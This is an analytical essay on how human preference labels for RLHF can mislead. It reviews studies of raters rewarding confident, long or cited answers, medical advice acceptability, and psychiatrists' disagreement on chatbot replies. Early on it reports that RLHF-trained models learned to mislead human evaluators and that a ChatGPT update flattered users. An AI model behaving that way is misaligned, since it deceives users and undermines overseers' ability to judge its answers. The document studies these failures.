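A rater who can't tell whether the claims in an answer about medicine or history are true still has to choose, and has to judge by how confident the answer sounds, how long it is, how well it reads, whether it cites sources and whether it fits what the rater already believes. These clues have some value, since people who know a subject often write about it at greater length and with more confidence. But a language model can produce all of them while getting the facts wrong.

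Suppose one answer is confident and wrong, and the other is hesitant and right. A share d of raters notice the error and choose the right answer. Of the others, a share c choose the confident one, so the wrong answer wins (1 − d) × c of the comparisons. If c is 70%, the wrong answer wins most comparisons unless at least 29% of raters notice the error. If fewer notice it, the reward model will score the wrong answer higher. It will probably also learn to reward confidence in general, because confidence looks similar across thousands of pairs, while factual errors vary from pair to pair.

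*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After the models went through ordinary RLHF training, people approved incorrect answers more often, by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems, although the models had become no better at either task. Agreeing with the user can earn rewards in the same way, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people.

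### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) deliberately varied how confident answers sounded. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a hidden instruction to most requests. The instruction asked for an answer that was authoritative and persuasive, cautious and uncertain, in technical language, or in words a child would understand. Crowd workers from Prolific marked errors in 1,500 answers, while a separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves. They call their own marks "expert" annotations, but their expertise was in language models, not in every subject the answers covered.

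| Style of answer | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

These figures exclude answers where the model refused the request. Even if every crowd mark was correct, the crowd caught only about one in eleven of the errors in authoritative answers, compared with one in five when there was no added instruction and more than half in cautious answers. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors the crowd reported.

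The researchers' percentages come from small samples, about 14 errors in 57 authoritative answers and 12 in 59 ordinary ones, so the authoritative answers may have been no less accurate. The crowd's percentages also seem to cover all the answers in each style, not just those the researchers checked. Neither problem could plausibly explain the gap between the crowd's 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6%.

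Confident answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show whether confidence raised the scores or better answers sounded more confident. In a separate analysis of ordinary answers, refusing a request lowered the score much more than a factual error did. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways.

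The crowd workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. With more time, they might have found many of the errors they missed.

### Long wrong answers against short right ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in the answers, so they knew which ones were wrong. They used GPT-4 to write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and edited them by hand. Some versions had about 100 words and others about 50. Some contained language mistakes, others minor factual errors (mostly invented names or wrong numbers) or major ones. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of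 flute playing and yoga.

The judges were 377 workers on Mechanical Turk and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji call the graduates experts, but they weren't specialists, and questions that needed special knowledge had been removed. Wu and Aji report Elo ratings, which follow the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. The table shows them as the share of comparisons that the correct answer should win, counting a tie as half a win.

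| Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Crowd | Graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long, several major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short | Long, several major errors | 42% | 69% |
| Short | Long, one minor error | 35% | 35% |

The crowd preferred 100 words of bad advice to 50 words of good advice. The graduates did not, but they were as willing as the crowd to forgive one minor error in a longer answer. That may be reasonable if the error is an invented name in a list of ways to relax, but it would be a serious failure if the error were a wrong dose.

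Subject knowledge can't explain much of the graduates' advantage on questions that anyone could answer. They may have read more carefully, since they spent about two minutes on each pair, while the crowd's interface enforced a wait of only 20 seconds. The graduates' ratings are also less certain, because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs.

Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, much as Coyne recommends. This improved GPT-4's judgments of accuracy but not the crowd's; a more precise question doesn't help if raters still don't check the answers. The crowd's accuracy ratings were almost the same for short correct answers (963) and short answers with several major errors (955).

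### Citations as a sign of accuracy

Newer models often search the web and cite what they find, which gives raters another visible feature to reward. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed general users' votes on such answers. Citations that supported the claim beside them made an answer more popular (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. Users seem to have rewarded the presence of sources without opening them.

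In *SciArena* (2025), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers who asked questions about scientific literature and compared pairs of answers with citations. Citations that did not support the answer counted against it (a coefficient of −0.154), and length helped less than on public voting sites (0.141 compared with 0.25 to 0.33). The voters may not explain all of this difference, because SciArena also removes bold text and bullet points and gives both models the same papers to work from.

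Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of these votes while controlling for the content of the answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, and the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Length had no significant effect.

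Experts can still be swayed by length. In a second dataset of 169 pairs judged by annotators with PhDs, Hou and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points. Every pair compared the same two models, so this effect may partly reflect other differences between them. Not all raters prefer fewer citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of citations had an almost decisive effect on votes for literature reviews, and that reviews citing a few important works often lost.

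### Medical advice that people would accept

A medical answer can mislead lay readers without being long. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patients' questions from a telemedicine site and had four physicians grade an older model's answers. Lay participants, who didn't know the grades, found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and often said they would follow the advice. The low-accuracy answers were no longer than the doctors', but participants found them easier to understand. However, the low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had only marked "maybe".

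Patients also have their own ideas about good treatment. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied this in Bangalore, India, where doctors often prescribe drugs that guidelines advise against. With two local physicians, they wrote conversations between a patient and two chatbots about three common conditions. Both chatbots diagnosed the condition correctly, but one recommended the treatment in the guidelines and the other recommended what a local doctor might prescribe.

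| Condition | Guideline treatment | Customary treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Adult with a cold | Rest, fluids, steam, and paracetamol for a higher fever | Rest, fluids, steam and five days of antibiotics |
| 18-month-old with watery diarrhea | Oral rehydration solution and zinc | Oral rehydration solution and an antidiarrheal drug |
| Young woman with tension headaches | Painkillers by mouth when needed | A paracetamol injection |

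The researchers approached 100 people at a large institution, from engineers to kitchen staff. Half had a university degree and half had no more than 12 years of school. Participants compared screenshots of the two conversations for each condition and said whose advice they would accept. The customary treatment was chosen at least two out of three times by 54% of them, which isn't statistically different from an even split, although the paper's abstract calls it a majority. The split by education is much clearer, with 72% of those without a degree preferring the customary chatbot, compared with 36% of those with one.

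Many participants expected a consultation to end in a prescription. "We can take rest by ourselves," said one, who asked why anyone would take time off work to hear that. Others relied on experience ("Antibiotics are a guarantee") or thought the customary chatbot sounded more like a doctor. Some called it smarter or more empathetic, although the conversations were otherwise equivalent and the researchers swapped them between the chatbots. Only two of the 100 participants gave the medical reason for refusing antibiotics, that they don't work against viruses.

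For another 100 people, the researchers added a short explanation to the guideline advice. In the diarrhea case, the explanation was that antidiarrheal drugs work quickly but are not recommended for children under two. With the explanations, 85% preferred the guideline chatbot, and the share rose in both education groups.

This is encouraging for chatbot designers, but it doesn't show that participants could now check the advice, because only the guideline chatbot gave an explanation. One participant said the explanation showed that the chatbot was "educated", but a well-written explanation for the wrong treatment would give the same impression. To separate the effect of the facts from the effect of being given a reason, the study would need a version in which the customary chatbot also defended its advice.

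Raghunath and colleagues asked which advice people would accept, so the answers are valid evidence of what people accept. A developer could use them to learn that "rest and drink fluids" needs an explanation. But if the developer trained a reward model on the same choices as labels of medical quality, the model would learn to favor unnecessary antibiotics from the labels given by people without a degree. Users' ratings of emotional support raise a similar problem, because what comforts a user can differ from what benefits them.

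### Time, sources and tools

Hiring experts is expensive, so a developer might first try to make checking easier for everyone else. How well this works depends on whether a person can look up the answer. The translation evaluators who had no required training but took their time found almost as many major errors as the professionals did. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers, time and the web helped very little. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access, when guessing would give 25%. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the field got 65%. The question writers designed GPQA to defeat web searches, so this gap may be larger than the usual advantage of expertise.

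Non-experts do better on ordinary factual claims. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had Prolific workers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Raters working alone with online research were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time.

The researchers then gave raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least certain, raters without help scored 69.3%. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict gave no significant overall improvement, because raters did better when the AI was right but made mistakes by following it when it was wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found that crowd workers leaned towards a language model's suggestions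 on a subjective task, and left open whether domain experts would be less influenced.

Practice seems to have helped more than the tools. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unassisted raters reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set. Quoted evidence no longer gave a significant advantage, and showing raters the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Some of the improvement may have come from more careful workers returning, or from raters taking longer. They averaged about 4.6 minutes per sentence, compared with 2.4 in the first round.

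Jain and colleagues got the highest accuracy, 91.3%, by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and sending the 280 uncertain sentences to people who had the quoted evidence. The study had no group of subject experts, so it can't show whether experts would have done better on those 280 sentences.

A source is also useful only to raters who read it closely. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that a recheck found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that human annotators had compared with their source texts and judged consistent. People found many of the missed errors after a language model pointed out possible ones, which increased the total by 31%. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed a simple attention check in a task with long texts, even though the researchers had screened them and offered a bonus for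 passing.

### Where experts also fail

Specialists have the clearest advantage when recognizing an error requires knowledge of the subject. But they still make mistakes, and scored only 74% on GPQA even after discounting questions in which they later identified flaws. Their ratings can also reflect things other than accuracy. In Shekar and colleagues' study, experts rated AI-written medical answers significantly higher when they didn't know where the answers came from. The text was the same, so at least one set of ratings must have reflected the source as well as the medical content.

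A developer who hires experts still has to hide the source of each answer, allow time for checking and let raters decline questions outside their field. A cardiologist judging answers to a question about skin disease, for example, may know enough to sound sure without knowing the correct answer.

### One wrong dose, three raters

In the diarrhea case from Bangalore, for example, the physicians' treatment plan for the 18-month-old was oral rehydration solution with 5 mL of zinc a day for two weeks. Suppose a parent asks how much zinc syrup to give, and a model produces two answers. Answer A is a clear, confident instruction to give 5 mL three times a day until the diarrhea stops. Answer B explains that the model can't examine the child, gives the usual advice of 5 mL once a day for two weeks, and tells the parent to confirm this with a pharmacist.

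A lay rater with no reference text compares a direct answer with a hesitant one. The direct answer's advice to take three doses a day and stop when the symptoms end sounds normal and sensible, so the rater will probably choose it unless they value caution for its own sake.

A lay rater with the treatment plan can compare it with answer A and see that A gives three times the daily amount and stops at the wrong time. This takes no medical training. A pharmacist may recognize the error without the plan, and can also judge how much harm it might do.

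The formula from the start of this section shows what a reward model would learn. The shares of raters who notice the error are invented, and 70% of those who miss it choose A.

| Rater | Share who notice the error | Share who choose A | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay rater | 10% | 63% | A leads by 0.53 |
| Lay rater with the treatment plan | 80% | 14% | B leads by 1.8 |
| Pharmacist | 95% | 3.5% | B leads by 3.3 |

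In this case either a reference text or a pharmacist would reverse the label, so the developer has more use for the text, which is cheaper. But suppose the parent also says that their syrup is twice as strong as the plan assumes. The right dose is now 2.5 mL, and a lay rater who looks for "5 mL" in the plan will reject it. Every lay rater with the same plan may make this mistake, in which case their labels will agree almost perfectly despite being wrong. The pharmacist knows that the right volume depends on the strength of the syrup. If the parent never mentions the strength, the pharmacist can't work out the dose either, and should prefer an answer that asks for it.

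## Mental health: psychiatrists who disagree with one another

A pharmacist can overrule a lay rater on the dose of zinc syrup because there is a correct one. There may be no such fact to settle a disagreement over a chatbot's reply to someone who feels hopeless, and experts may want different things from the reply. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three certified psychiatrists agreed when they scored the same answers.

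### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

The researchers wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis or ADHD, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Their rubric described every level of every factor. They first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other examples, then scored the answers alone.

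The table gives their agreement and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
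| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and the ICCs for all eight factors are below that. When all the scores are pooled, the ICC is 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation came from differences between the answers.

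Disagreement varied by topic. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for each answer lay from their average. The mean distance was 0.598 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for answers about ADHD, a statistically significant but small difference. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 5 have a mean distance of 0.44. The mean distance was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers about hallucinations, although the paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm first. Still, seven of the ten most disputed answers were about suicide or self-harm.

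### What the negative alpha means

Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Expected disagreement is the disagreement between scores paired at random from all raters' pooled scores. Alpha is negative when raters' scores for the same answer disagree more than these random pairs do.

This can happen even when no raters react to the answers in opposite ways. Suppose A and B give every answer a 4 and C gives every answer a 2. On each answer, two of the three pairs of raters (67%) disagree. Two scores drawn at random from all the scores differ only 44% of the time, because the draw sometimes picks the same rater twice. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/0.44, or about −0.5, the lowest value possible with three raters.

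The boundaries scores resemble this example. C gave a 2 to 332 (92%) of the 360 answers. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 to 163 (96%) of the 170 answers that A gave a 4. That is close to C's overall rate, so knowing A's score does little to help predict C's. Their averages differ by 1.69 points, the largest gap in the study.

This study's ICC counts a strict rater's lower scores as disagreement, but a constant gap matters less for RLHF because a rater who marks every answer down equally still prefers the same ones. C's actual boundaries scores, however, would usually yield no preference, because two randomly chosen answers would both get a 2 about 85% of the time. The psychiatrists never chose between two answers directly, so the reliability figures can't show how often their preference labels would conflict.

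### Three outlooks

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three outlooks.

Psychiatrist A, a child and adolescent specialist with four years of experience, first asked "could this hurt someone?" about every answer. A generally accepted harmless answers, even if they did little good. B, an adult psychiatrist with 13 years of experience, worried about answers that were safe but "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat", and so cared most about empathy and practical next steps. C, who had eight years of experience with both age groups, stressed that advice suited to one culture could be wrong for another. C wanted the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional, because it cannot know who is reading or what help they can get.

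These outlooks explain the boundaries scores well, but not the harm scores. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the answers as more harmful than the others did, because C gave the highest scores on both harm factors. In their rubric, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's scores indicate the least harm. Alternatively, C may have read the harm scales backwards, in which case some of the disagreement comes from a mistake rather than from clinical philosophy.

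### One answer and its average

A hypothetical reply to one of the study's prompts shows how the outlooks turn into scores. The user is drinking more often, has longer hangovers that affect work, and has a wife who wants them to cut back. Suppose a chatbot replies warmly, suggests writing down each drink, and recommends seeing a doctor, but doesn't mention that it is an AI.

Psychiatrist A gives the reply a 4 for boundaries because it does not pose as therapy and recommends professional help. B also gives it a 4, because B thinks the user would keep talking. C gives it a 2 because the reminder is missing. The average is 3.33, and the nearest rubric level is 3, which describes an answer with a partial disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor". This reply has no disclaimer, so none of the three psychiatrists would accept that description of it.

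Now suppose a second version opens with a reminder that it comes from an AI and not a professional. A still gives it a 4, B finds it colder and gives it a 3, and C raises the score to 4. The average goes up to 3.67 because C's score rose by two points and B's fell by only one. A model trained on the averages would therefore learn to add the reminder, even though only C prefers the version with it, B prefers the version without it, and A has no preference.

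An average rating can be useful even if it matches no one's opinion, because a reward only has to put answers in a sensible order. Here, though, the order depends on how much of the scale each psychiatrist uses, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a chatbot should issue reminders.

The rubric made this conflict likely. For boundaries, level 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, while level 4 describes one that clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care when warranted. The reply about drinking has no disclaimer but recommends a doctor, so it fits half of each description. If the researchers had asked separately whether the chatbot says it is an AI and whether it recommends professional help, A and C would probably have given the same answers. They could still have disagreed about whether chatbots must include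 the disclaimer, but the researchers would have had one policy question to settle instead of 360 conflicting scores.

### Clinicians who agreed

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, report much higher agreement. They tested VERA-MH, which uses simulated conversations and a rubric to check how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Language models played users at no, low, high or immediate risk, and clinicians judged the chatbot's replies.

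The rubric covers five dimensions: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of AI. The clinicians answered specific questions, mostly with yes or no, rather than scoring these dimensions from 1 to 5. A fixed rule then turned their answers into a rating of "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm", or, if the user showed no sign of risk, "not relevant". A single harmful behavior was enough for the harmful rating.

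A preprint of the study, Bentley, Belli and colleagues' *VERA-MH* (2026), also gives agreement for each dimension and describes the training.

| | Psychiatrists' study | VERA-MH study |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists | Six psychologists, counselors and family therapists, three per conversation |
| Material | 360 single answers on ten kinds of risk | 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns about suicide risk |
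| Rubric | Eight scores from 1 to 5 | A form with 30 specific items |
| Training | One 90-minute session | Practice on 40 conversations with feedback, then selection |
| Alpha, all dimensions pooled | 0.147 | 0.77 |
| Alpha for single dimensions | −0.203 to 0.209 | 0.45 to 0.74 |

The choice of statistic explains little of this gap, because alpha is far higher in the VERA-MH study whether the dimensions are pooled or separate. But the pooled alpha of 0.77 overstates agreement, since every dimension scored lower on its own. The share of harmful ratings varied widely by dimension. A language model using the same form rated half the conversations harmful for failing to ask about risk, but only about 3% harmful for ignoring the limits of AI. Raters who share such a pattern look more consistent when all dimensions are pooled than when each is measured alone.

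The clearest comparison is on boundaries, where alpha was −0.203 among the psychiatrists and 0.74 in the VERA-MH study. Under the VERA-MH rubric, a chatbot is suboptimal if it never reminds the user that it is an AI. The rubric's designers had already decided the question that divided A and C, so clinicians with either outlook could give the same rating.

Training and selection also raised agreement. Six counselors and therapists started the practice rounds, but only the four whose ratings best matched an expert's joined the two psychologists in the study. Bentley and colleagues gave the raters general feedback after each set of 30 conversations. All six raters worked for Spring Health, a mental health company that also employed most of the researchers, so the raters may have shared habits that clinicians elsewhere don't have.

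The material probably also made agreement easier. A chatbot that ignores a clear statement of suicidal intent is easy to tell apart from one that asks about safety and gives a crisis number. In the psychiatrists' study, most answers scored close to 4 or above on harm, so there was little variation between answers for the ICC to measure.

Clinical training alone can't explain the higher agreement, because GPT-4o, using the same form, agreed with the clinicians' majority ratings at an alpha of 0.81. Narrow definitions also help people without clinical training. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), trained lay annotators judged specific features of therapy conversations, including four aspects of empathy, and their ICCs with one another were all at least 0.60. The psychiatrists' ICC was 0.204 for the broad factor "empathy and validation".

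Even with the VERA-MH form, clinicians gave different ratings in 229 of 1,350 paired judgments, and in about 63 of these one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The scoring rule makes such large disagreements likely, because a rating can drop from the top category to the bottom one if a clinician notices one missing crisis resource.

Together, the two studies suggest that much of the psychiatrists' low reliability came from the rating instrument and the material they rated. Agreement in the VERA-MH study shows that clinicians can apply a rule consistently, but they may not all think it is the right rule. In Coyne's terms, the VERA-MH clinicians worked mainly as an extension of the rubric's designers, while the psychiatrists had more room to supply evidence of their own views.

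### Comfort and agreement with the user

Clinicians may also agree about one part of a supportive reply and disagree about another. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) divides emotional support into three constructs. Suppose someone writes that their sister missed their birthday because she doesn't care about them. "That sounds painful" soothes the user. "Could something else have kept her away?" reframes the event. "She clearly doesn't care about you" endorses the user's interpretation, although the chatbot can't know whether it is true.

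The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer nearly 3,000 Reddit posts as itself, as a friend and as a therapist. Two other language models scored the answers. Answering as a friend or a therapist made GPT-5.6 more soothing, but it endorsed more and reframed less as a friend, and did the reverse as a therapist.

Two raters from a university counseling program then judged 60 of the answers. Ninety-four American adults from Prolific judged those 60 and 30 others, with about three lay raters per answer.

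| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically trained raters with each other (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay raters with each other (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Average lay rating with average expert rating (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Behaviors marked by both experts that the lay majority also found | 86% | 67% | 60% |

These kappas give partial credit for near misses, so they are roughly comparable to an ICC. The two experts agreed far more on comfort than Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists did on empathy. They agreed only moderately on endorsement, and with just 60 answers the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.04 to 0.64.

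Chi and colleagues emphasize that lay raters missed 40% of the endorsement that both experts had found, meaning the lay majority missed 12 of 30 instances. A third expert might also have missed a good share of these, since the two experts often disagreed about endorsement. The average lay rating matched the experts' average (0.41) about as well as the two experts matched each other.

Lay raters stood in for users, since the study had no judgments from the people who wrote the posts. They rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The default answers averaged 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78, and the differences were not statistically significant. A developer who trained only on these ratings would therefore have little reason to choose the therapist's style over the friend's.

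Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings can fail to reveal endorsement. That is plausible, but equal average ratings don't prove that raters are indifferent to endorsement. In the full set of answers, the friend and the therapist differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations on endorsement, and they also differed in other ways, so this comparison could easily miss a preference for being agreed with. A stronger test would compare answers that are equally warm and differ only in whether they endorse the user's interpretation.

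Overall ratings can also hide differences between professionals and the public. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general participants both tended to rate answers from language models above those from human therapists. The study had only 23 therapist responses, too few to compare the two groups closely. If both groups mainly reward clarity and kindness, their overall ratings will look alike even when only the therapists would object to what an answer endorses.

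### Can the disagreement be reduced?

Jafari and colleagues call the psychiatrists' disagreement irreducible. They argue that the psychiatrists had conflicting standards, so further discussion would not reveal a correct answer. They also argue that pressing the psychiatrists to agree would produce conformity instead of independent judgment, which is a reasonable warning about the selection and feedback in the VERA-MH study. A and C do seem to differ in values on reminders, but the evidence that the disagreement is irreducible is weak for most of the other factors.

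Each of the three outlooks belongs to only one psychiatrist, so the study can't separate a clinical philosophy from an individual's habits. Another psychiatrist who put safety first might have scored the answers quite differently from A. The outlooks also come from interviews held after the scoring, when the researchers were looking for explanations of the patterns in the scores, and a person can give a coherent reason for a score without having used it at the time.

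No psychiatrist scored the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently. Clinical evidence should settle much of whether an answer is correct, yet the ICC for correctness was 0.204, no higher than for empathy. This suggests that something besides conflicting values lowered agreement.

Missing context is another likely cause. The psychiatrists judged single replies to invented messages, without knowing the user's age, history or support at home. B described having to imagine the recipient and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists with the same values could give different scores because one pictured an isolated teenager and the other an adult already in treatment. A developer could test this by adding a short patient history to each message and having the psychiatrists score the replies again.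 Closer scores would show that they had partly disagreed about who the patient was, and any remaining disagreement between A and C over the reminder would be about what an AI should do.

More context would probably not remove all disagreement. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which clinicians' agreement about patients ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. They also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Psychiatrists who all want to prevent suicide may therefore disagree about which reply would do so, and there are no outcomes to show who is right because no real person acted on the advice.

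Jafari and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. Their study still shows that a developer can't assume qualified raters, a detailed rubric and a short training session will produce consistent scores.

### Average, keep the distribution or choose

A developer can train on labels like these in three ways. The simplest is to average them, which gives stable scores with enough raters. If other psychiatrists differed as much as these three, averaging the scores of about seven would give an ICC of 0.75 for active listening, but reaching the same ICC for boundaries would take about 32 psychiatrists. The result would be a reliable estimate of the average psychiatrist's opinion, but it would not settle a policy question such as the reminder.

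Developers can instead keep the whole distribution of scores. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they start rating and storing it with each label. The reward r(x, y) would then become r(x, y, o), where o is the outlook. Such a model could predict a high boundaries score for the reply about drinking under A's outlook and a low one under C's. It would need labels from several raters with each outlook, or it would only learn to imitate individual raters.

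Keeping the distribution only postpones the choice between outlooks, because the language model still has to write one reply. Jafari and colleagues propose using strong disagreement as a signal for human review or more cautious behavior. Human review makes sense where a person is available, but "more cautious" is harder to define because A, B and C disagree about what caution requires. B may consider it risky to send every distressed user to a hotline if that ends the conversation.

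Experts who disagree about how an ideal model should behave may still agree that one model is better than another. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) describes a model trained for several goals at once. Licensed clinicians preferred its answers to the original model's on every dimension they judged. A developer can therefore make progress on the preferences experts share before settling the rest.

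The remaining option is to choose an outlook openly. A crisis line could decide that its chatbot must always identify itself as an AI, write that into the rubric, and hire clinicians to apply it. Others could then see the rule and object to it, which is harder when the decision is hidden in an average. The crisis line should describe the rule as its own, because presenting it as the consensus of psychiatrists would be the mistake Coyne calls misattribution.

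Choosing one outlook is harder for a general assistant, because the next user may want a few tips for a stressful week or may be in immediate danger, and a single outlook may serve one of them badly. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a model could infer the situation from the conversation and switch outlooks, but they describe this as an open problem. The model would have to estimate the user's risk from text alone, and the psychiatrists themselves had little confidence in doing that.

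## Interface design: ranking against the designers' usual ways of working

The psychiatrists could object to a chatbot's reply only by lowering its score. A designer who picks the better of two screens can express even less, because the click doesn't record what the designer would change. At work, designers more often comment on a screen, mark it up or redraw parts of it. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, tested whether these forms of feedback produce better preference labels than ranking does. The same 21 professional designers at Apple tried every form, so none had better-qualified raters.

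### Four tasks in an hour

The designers had between two and more than 30 years of experience. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model for writing code, generated the screens, producing 32 different web pages for each of about 200 short descriptions. UIClip, a model that scores how well designed a screenshot looks, then selected the eight highest-scoring pages for each description. This removed the obvious failures and left plausible screens that needed subtler criticism.

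Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each task, in random order:

- In ranking, they saw two screens side by side and clicked the better-designed one.
- In commenting, they typed a list of criticisms of a single screen.
- In sketching, they drew boxes or points on a screen and attached a comment to each.
- In revising, they edited the screen themselves in a design program that happens to be called Sketch.

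| Task | Annotations | Average time for each | Designers' estimate of its share of their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 9% |
| Commenting | 152 | 87 seconds | 26% |
| Sketching | 181 | 73 seconds | 26% |
| Revising | 64 | 3.5 minutes | 33% |

Sketching was faster than commenting because designers could point at an element instead of describing where it was. Their sketched comments were half as long as their typed ones, but there were more of them. The sketched comments were also usually more specific, such as "make this text larger", while typed comments tended to be general, such as a complaint about poor information hierarchy.

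The ranking task asked designers which of two screens was better or, if both were bad, which would make a better starting point for repairs. Designers might reject an ugly screen with a sound layout on the first question but choose it on the second, and the recorded click doesn't show which question they answered.

### Turning a criticism into a pair

Ranking directly supplies a chosen screen and a rejected one. For revisions, Wu and colleagues converted the web page into a file the designer could edit. They used the edited version as the chosen screen and the unedited file as the rejected one, without using a language model.

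A designer might comment on a checkout page that "the total is hard to find". To turn such comments into preference pairs, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder 32B the page's code and the designer's comments, and told it to incorporate the feedback. They then rendered the new code in a browser and used the screenshot as the chosen screen and the original as the rejected one.

With a sketch, the designer might draw a box around the total price and write "make this text larger". A program divides the area that the box shares with each page element by the total area the two cover together, then picks the element with the highest result. If the box measures 200 by 50 pixels and the price inside it measures 180 by 40, the result is 7,200 / 10,000, or 0.72. For the 400-by-300 panel that surrounds them both, it is 10,000 / 120,000, or 0.08. The program therefore attaches the comment to the code for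 the price, so that Qwen can apply it to the right element when rewriting the page.

When designers commented or sketched, the researchers labeled the rewritten screen as better because it was based on a designer's criticism. The designers did not choose it themselves, and the paper describes no step in which they checked it. If Qwen enlarged the total but pushed the payment button off the page, the new version would still be labeled as better.

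### Whose agreement

Six members of the research team, all experts in human–computer interaction, then gave 695 ratings on a sample of the pairs. They didn't know which task a pair came from or which screen was marked as better in the data.

| Task | Why the data marks a screen as better | How often researchers also chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The designer picked it | 49.2% |
| Commenting | Qwen rewrote it from the designer's comments | 57.3% |
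| Sketching | Qwen rewrote it from comments tied to page elements | 63.6% |
| Revising | The designer edited it | 76.1% |

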